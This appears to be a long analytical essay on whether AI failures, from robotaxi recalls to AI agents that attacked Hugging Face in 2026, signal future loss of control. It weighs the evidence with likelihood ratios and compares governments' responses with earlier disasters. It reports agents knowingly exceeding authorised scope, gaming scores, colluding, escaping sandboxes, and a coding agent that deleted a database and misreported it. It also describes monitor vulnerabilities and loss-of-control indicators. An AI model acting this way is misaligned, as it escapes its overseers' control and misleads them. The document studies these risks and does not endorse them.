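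That comparison is too harsh on some companies. Waymo traced its school-bus fault to a particular software release, and OpenAI traced ChatGPT's flattery to the signals it had used in training, although it reported no experiment to confirm this. But knowing what went into a model's training doesn't explain how the finished model works, and Yudkowsky and Soares are right that such an explanation is largely missing for language models.

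A more serious objection is that their position seems inconsistent. If the behaviour of weak systems is uninformative, cheating and attempted escapes by today's models are not evidence of danger, yet they list these as warning signs. If such behaviour raises the probability of danger, its absence must lower that probability.

People who see alarming behaviour by weak AI systems as evidence of future danger can consistently take little reassurance from good behaviour. Suppose, with invented figures, that a weak system has a 10 per cent chance of doing something alarming if advanced AI will be uncontrollable, and a 5 per cent chance if it will not. An alarming act then has a likelihood ratio of 2, while quiet behaviour has a ratio of 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.95. Bad behaviour should therefore raise concern much more than good behaviour lowers it. People who argue this way still have to say which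 behaviour counts, since a model inventing a refund rule does not, and why that behaviour would be less likely if advanced AI were controllable.

In August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that weak systems might never produce an unmistakable alarm. Within a year, hundreds of AI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face, without killing anyone. Kapoor and Narayanan can fairly call the attack an early warning of the kind they expected, though Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably reply that it was not unmistakable, since people still dispute what it meant.

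### Whether the mechanism is shared

Much of the disagreement is about whether the cause of a small failure would persist in a more capable system. Some causes clearly would not. For example, a car's failure to recognise traffic cones is not evidence about an AI that plans a cyberattack. But giving an agent more access than it needs would remain a risk, because a more capable agent with the same access could do the same damage or worse.

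Researchers have tried to describe the shared mechanism in general terms. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, combined normal accident theory and high-reliability theory with AI safety principles to cover both ordinary accidents and the risks that come with greater intelligence. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies Leveson's method to loss of control over AI. Leveson treats every accident as a failure of control, so her method covers both an accident involving an unsupervised taxi and an AI agent's escape.

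Comparing deployed systems with more advanced AI is useful for finding weak points before an accident, but a description broad enough to cover both Robodebt and a superintelligence will make their mechanisms look alike whether or not they are. Both can have what Arnold and Toner call failures of assurance, where people do not watch closely or cannot intervene. The similarity is much more doubtful for Yudkowsky and Soares's main fear, that an AI will work against the people supervising it, because the chatbots that gave wrong answers and the cars that stopped in traffic were not doing that.

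### Whether greater capability helps

Even a shared mechanism may fade as systems improve. Fabricated answers, for example, should become rarer as models learn more. Other faults may get worse, and the best evidence comes from the Hugging Face investigation. According to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, OpenAI identified four problems: its agents found unintended ways to score well, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. Customers also pay for persistence and cooperation, so a developer cannot simply train them away, and a more capable agent will have more of both.

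Kapoor and Narayanan expect better control to offset this, and are "cautiously optimistic" that it can keep pace if companies invest in it. They report that many people in AI safety fear the opposite, because agents may learn to reason covertly, which would make them harder to monitor. There are not yet enough comparable tests to settle this by looking at a trend.

Total harm from AI agents can rise even as their failure rate falls. Suppose agents exceed their authorised scope in one task in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, while companies give them 20 times as many tasks and the average incident does three times as much damage. Total harm is then six times what it was (0.1 × 20 × 3), although each agent is ten times as reliable. These figures are invented, but in such a case the people reassured by better reliability could be describing the situation correctly, and so could those worried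 about scale.

### Whether people get another try

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on trial and error, which works only if people survive the errors. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes catastrophic risks, which affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery, from existential risks, which allow no recovery. After an existential catastrophe, nobody could learn from the mistake and add better safeguards.

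Every failure described in earlier sections, including the fatal ones, was reversible in the sense that people could still try to correct its causes. After the deaths, investigators worked out what had gone wrong and recommended changes. Waymo could keep trying to repair its cars because each incursion into a closed lane left the company, the regulator and the freeway intact.

The risk of learning from failures depends on how often they are irreversible. Suppose, for illustration, that engineers need ten failures to get a system right. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible failure is about 10 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If each has a 20 per cent chance, it is about 89 per cent. On the normal-technology view, the chance per failure is close to zero, because companies will limit what AI systems can reach and defenders will harden whatever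 the systems might attack. Yudkowsky and Soares think that for a superintelligence it is nearly 100 per cent. Both sides predicted that weak systems would fail in recoverable ways, so a record of only recoverable failures can't show which side is right.

### Whether an unreliable system can be dangerous

Cummings treats AI's unreliability as a reason not to fear that it will outsmart people. Whether unreliability is a good reason depends on how many times the system has to succeed.

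AI agents that fail too often to be useful as employees can still be dangerous, because some harms require only one success. If each of 700 agents independently has a 1 per cent chance of finding a way into a company's computers, the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 99.9 per cent. OpenAI's agents also shared what they found, so no agent had to find a way in on its own.

Other harms require a long run without a mistake. Suppose the agents must also stay hidden, and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaving a trace that somebody notices. The chance that all 700 go unnoticed is less than 0.1 per cent. An AI trying to take control from people gradually, over months, would have to avoid exposing itself the whole time, so unreliability does protect against that kind of harm.

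Today's agents are therefore more dangerous when they break into systems than when they conspire. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly treat the 2026 incidents as mainly a security problem, with cyberattacks as the urgent risk. But the trace agents leave protects against conspiracy only if someone acts on it, so the protection is weaker than the arithmetic suggests. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

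### A recall, an outage and an agent out of bounds

Someone unsure whether people will lose control of more capable AI can use the likelihood ratio to see how much each kind of event should change their estimate. The probabilities in the table are invented, and readers who disagree with them can substitute their own.

| Event | Probability if people will lose control | Probability if they will keep it | Likelihood ratio |
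|---|---|---|---|
| A company recalls its robotaxis | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| A networking fault takes a chatbot offline | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |
| An agent exceeds its authorised scope | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 |
| An agent recognises the limit and carries on | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 |

Describing the recall in more detail does not make it much more useful as evidence. Waymo's repairs for closed lanes failed more than once, which is somewhat more likely if complex systems are too hard for people to manage than if institutions can manage AI. Suppose the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.35, a ratio of 1.43. California then took the cars off the freeways, which is more likely if institutions can manage AI. If the probabilities, in the same order, are 0.50 and 0.70, the ratio is 0.71. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 1.02 again. Including only one of these events would make the recall seem to favor one of the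 two views.

An outage caused by a networking fault does not involve the model's behaviour, so it is equally likely under both hypotheses. Outages do show how much people depend on an AI, although most so far have lasted only a few hours. That matters because the more people depend on an AI, the longer they will hesitate to switch it off if it misbehaves.

The details matter most when an agent exceeds its authorised scope. Replit's agent deleted a database it had permission to delete, which a confused program might do whichever view of AI's future is correct. Confusion is a less plausible explanation for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Mint quotes one that noted the attack was "outside intended scope", observed that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same, and concluded, "We should continue." On the table's figures, this case would raise someone's estimate of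 the probability of losing control from 10 per cent to about 18 per cent.

A less alarming explanation is that the model carried on because of how it was trained and tested. Dan Shipper, Every's chief executive, points out in *Agents Find a Way* (2026) that OpenAI had trained the model to be unusually persistent and had removed its cybersecurity safeguards. The model was also taking a test of its ability to break into software. According to The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control*, some of the tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended. If almost any capable model would have carried on in those conditions, the probabilities might be 0.90 and 0.75. The ratio would then fall to 1.2, and the probability of losing control would rise only to about 12 per cent. To find out which explanation is better, researchers would have to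 repeat the test on the same model with its ordinary training and safeguards and see whether it stopped.

However, Shipper's explanation makes OpenAI look careless, which also bears on the risk. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of losing control if AI companies are generally careful and a 20 per cent chance if they are not, and starts out 70 per cent sure that they are careful. The overall probability is 9.5 per cent. If an incident like this is ten times as likely in a careless industry, confidence that companies are careful falls from 70 to 19 per cent, and the probability of losing control rises to about 17 per cent. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2, the same as in the table for an agent that knowingly crossed a line. The calculation assumes nothing about what the agents understood, but it does assume that the companies will be no more careful with the next generation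 of models than they were in July 2026.

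## Whether incidents lead people and institutions to act

A failure makes later systems safer only if somebody notices it, works out the cause and changes something before the same fault does worse damage. After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing and the FAA knew about the fault and were still working on a fix when a second aircraft crashed 132 days later.

People who expect institutions to manage AI are relying on them to learn faster than that. Much of the disagreement is about warning shots. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a clear one will come in time, and even a clear one would help only if people acted on it.

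### The hope that an accident will change minds

Many people who work on AI policy expect governments to do little about catastrophic risks until something goes visibly wrong. Losing control of AI sounds like science fiction to a busy legislator, and it is hard to slow down a profitable industry with only an argument. An accident would show that the danger was real.

People who expect incidents to lead to action often cite Chernobyl as a precedent. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted two treaties, one requiring countries to warn others about nuclear accidents and one on helping each other afterwards.

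Incidents that fall short of catastrophe can still prompt governments to act. In May 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, and the company shut down a pipeline that supplied fuel to much of the eastern United States. Drivers queued for petrol, and within three weeks the federal government had issued its first compulsory cybersecurity rules for pipelines. A more sophisticated attack cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015, but only for a few hours, and few people outside the security world remember it.

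The political scientist John Kingdon argued that policy changes when three things coincide: a problem that people can't ignore, a workable solution and a favourable political mood. An accident supplies the problem and may make the mood more favourable, but somebody must already have prepared the solution.

Accidents can also help engineers even when politicians ignore the accidents. A real failure includes details that nobody would have thought to test, and engineers can try to reproduce it and check whether a repair works.

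### How a warning can go to waste

People may not recognize an AI accident at first. If the same faulty AI agent controlled the pumps at five water companies, and all five lost pressure in the same week, one company might blame a sensor, another a burst main and a third a hacker. By the time an investigator connected the cases, most people might have accepted one of these accounts, and the companies' lawyers would have reasons to defend those explanations.

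A warning sign from a weak system can also seem funny. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened several of its users. It couldn't carry out the threats, so people shared them as jokes. Microsoft limited the length of conversations, which was a reasonable fix for a chatbot but didn't explain why the model had made threats.

People may also grow used to small failures. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in its booster rockets on several earlier flights. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People can take a near miss as evidence either that disaster was close or that the safeguards were good enough.

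Even people who take a warning seriously may respond by building more AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its coding tool to carry out most of a hacking campaign. The company argued that it should keep developing such models because defenders need the same abilities. This argument may be right, but it means an AI-assisted cyberattack could increase spending on AI instead of slowing its development.

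These objections suggest that people need to agree beforehand on what would count as a warning, though they don't show that warnings always fail. Without that agreement, "warning shot" may just mean an event that persuaded whoever is using the term, and someone else will see the same event as a bug that engineers have already fixed.

### What earlier disasters led to

International agreements are a demanding test of whether incidents lead to action, because governments often change their own laws without signing a treaty. They still matter for AI because a country that restricts its own companies may worry about falling behind a rival.

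| Event | What helped or hindered agreement | International result |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Almost no radiation escaped, and the United States could fix its own rules | No treaty |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | The United Nations had prepared the ground, and manufacturers were developing substitutes | A binding treaty in 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Fallout crossed borders, its source was clear, and the International Atomic Energy Agency could draft treaties | Two binding treaties in five months |
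| Fukushima, 2011 | The source was clear, and the agency and its treaties already existed | A non-binding action plan |
| Covid-19, from 2020 | Countries disputed the virus's origin and competed for vaccines | A treaty text in 2025, without the United States or any power of enforcement |

In the successful cases, much was already in place before the crisis. The Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, so nobody had to persuade it to join a new body during the Cold War. In the ozone case, scientists had warned about the chemicals in 1974, and the industry resisted regulation for about a decade. The chemical company DuPont then supported a treaty once it had substitutes to sell.

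The response to a small accident can become a model for the response to a larger one. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry set up an institute to inspect its own plants, although the accident produced no treaty. Operators around the world copied the idea after Chernobyl.

Five cases can't establish a rule, particularly when people choose famous disasters and explain them afterwards. Perrow's theory has the same weakness. Fukushima also fits the pattern badly, because it had a clear cause and a capable agency but led only to a voluntary plan, perhaps partly because the Chernobyl treaties already covered the most obvious gaps.

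Some of the conditions that helped countries respond to the Chernobyl accident in 1986 are missing for AI. No international body has both the technical knowledge and the standing to draft an AI treaty in a few months, and the leading countries in AI are competing with each other. The cause of an AI accident may also be harder to establish than the source of radioactive fallout, because a company can blame the model, the user or an attacker.

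### Deciding in advance what to watch for

In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published a list of signs that people might be losing control of AI. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrowed the method from Cold War intelligence analysts, who listed what an enemy would probably do before an attack and then watched for it. They call a behaviour to watch for an indicator, and evidence that it has happened an indication. They propose seven indicators:

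- **Scheming:** the system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while appearing to comply.
- **Deception:** it systematically gives people false beliefs.
- **Manipulation:** it exploits vulnerable users or weak supervision, or works with other AI systems to get around human control.
- **Self-preservation:** it tries to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** it obtains access, permissions or help beyond what people have allowed.
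- **Goal misgeneralisation:** it competently pursues the wrong goal, which had produced the right results in training.
- **Drift:** its safe behaviour gradually degrades as people use and update it.

Warning levels run from 0 to 5, depending on how serious the signs are. At Level 1 the signs appear only in research, and at Level 2 isolated incidents occur in ordinary use. Level 3 requires consistent patterns across several deployments. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5 the controls have failed and large-scale harm is occurring. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), the main difference between Levels 3 and 4 is whether people can still reverse the situation.

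Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, and one of their examples shows how hard it would be to choose. They write that after Replit's agent deleted a live database, it created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly claimed that the deletion could not be undone. They see deception, self-preservation and scheming in this. Three indicators in a single case are a sign of Level 4, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also call the event isolated and quickly contained, which suggests Level 2. A confused agent might also have filled an empty database with invented records without trying to hide anything.

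The list of observed signs is also too broad. It includes a study that found security flaws in about 12 per cent of more than 7,700 files of AI-generated code. Human programmers write insecure code too, so such flaws are weak evidence of loss of control. If ordinary bugs count as signs, there will always be a warning, and officials will learn to ignore it.

The scale did not allow for agents breaking into a real company during a test, as happened at Hugging Face. The agents gained unauthorised access and worked together, but Level 1 covers signs seen only in research or controlled evaluations. Clearer rules could fix this. Even an imperfect scale, published in February, makes it harder to decide in August that an event never mattered.

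### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

The companies responded to the 2026 break-ins before any government did. Heath (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. Axios put the pause at two weeks. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

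OpenAI's first round of changes did not prevent an incident in September, when one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company contained the incident and stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

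During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. Some escaped through previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it had fixed these flaws and had found no easy way that agents could have escaped while hiding from its monitors. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked.

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Its developers had fixed the mistake in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk. But they did not release a new version at the time, so users remained exposed.

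These responses took up OpenAI's time and delayed a product, so they were more than public relations. But OpenAI decided when to stop and when it was safe to start again, and outsiders have confirmed only part of its account. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

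OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. The public had heard of only a few such cases. Some of the others may have been trivial, but there were so many that OpenAI seems to have learned much more by searching its records after July than it had noticed at the time.

### What governments promised

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to review the audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

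The companies set their first deadlines more than two months later, at a meeting with officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Commitment | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a process for introducing internal controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Have minimum standards for those controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
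| Have an independent board committee review compliance | The companies "will aim" for 31 January 2027 |

None of these deadlines had passed at the time of that meeting. If the companies meet them all, the minimum standards will be in place about six and a half months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. An outside auditor could help considerably, but only if it has enough access to find problems and is free to report them.

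The accord was also a choice against stronger measures. In June Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine powerful models before their release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the later accord as an apparent move towards a lighter approach. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Congress had at least one other proposal, a bipartisan bill from September 2025 under which the Department of Energy might have to evaluate AI systems for loss of control.

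Some officials are still investigating. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in in September. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is examining possible unfair or deceptive practices at several AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to demand documents and executives' testimony. Axios reports that the FTC investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in. If that is right, the break-in did not prompt the investigation. In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, which is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due after 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027.

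So far, the sceptics have been closer to the truth about governments. In the 140 days from Hugging Face's disclosure of the attack to 3 December, the main American response to the break-ins was a voluntary accord with future deadlines. Governments negotiated two binding treaties in about the same time after Chernobyl. The comparison is harsh, because the agents killed nobody and Chernobyl spread radiation across Europe. A deadly AI accident might well produce a stronger response.

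California banned Waymo from driving on freeways although nobody had reported an injury in that case either, which suggests that severity alone doesn't determine whether institutions act. The state could act quickly because driverless cars already needed its permission to operate. OpenAI needed no such permission to resume training. For AI agents, giving a regulator the power to stop a dangerous activity before the next accident may matter more than how frightening that accident is.

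### What people say in surveys

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now, as some critics fear. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments in which a total of 10,800 participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were already much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

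This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between risks. It is weaker evidence about Cummings's complaint, which concerned officials' time. A regulator with ten engineers has fewer to assign to superintelligence if some are working on robotaxis. The experiments also measured opinions soon after people read a few headlines, so they don't show what months of coverage would do.

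Surveys show that Americans' fear of self-driving cars rose after the Tempe crash. The American Automobile Association (AAA) found in late 2017 that 63 per cent of American drivers would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. In April 2018, a few weeks after the crash, the figure was 73 per cent. Each survey had about 1,000 respondents, so the ten-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance alone. A Tesla driver using Autopilot had also died that March, so the surveys can't isolate the effect of Tempe. The figure was still 71 per cent the following January.

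Concern about AI in general rose sharply without an accident. The Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023, in surveys of about 11,000 people each. ChatGPT became famous between the two surveys. In June 2025, a year before the break-in at Hugging Face, the share was 50 per cent in a survey of 5,023 people.

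Public concern can push politicians to act, but it is weak evidence about the risk. Whether or not advanced AI is controllable, heavy news coverage would probably make people more worried, so their concern does little to show which is true. Most survey respondents also have little direct knowledge of what they are judging. In AAA's 2025 survey, 61 per cent of drivers said they were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle and 13 per cent said they would trust one, although Waymo's cars were already having far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

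A lack of concern is also weak evidence of safety. In September 2018, hardly any airline passengers were worried about MCAS, because hardly any had heard of it.
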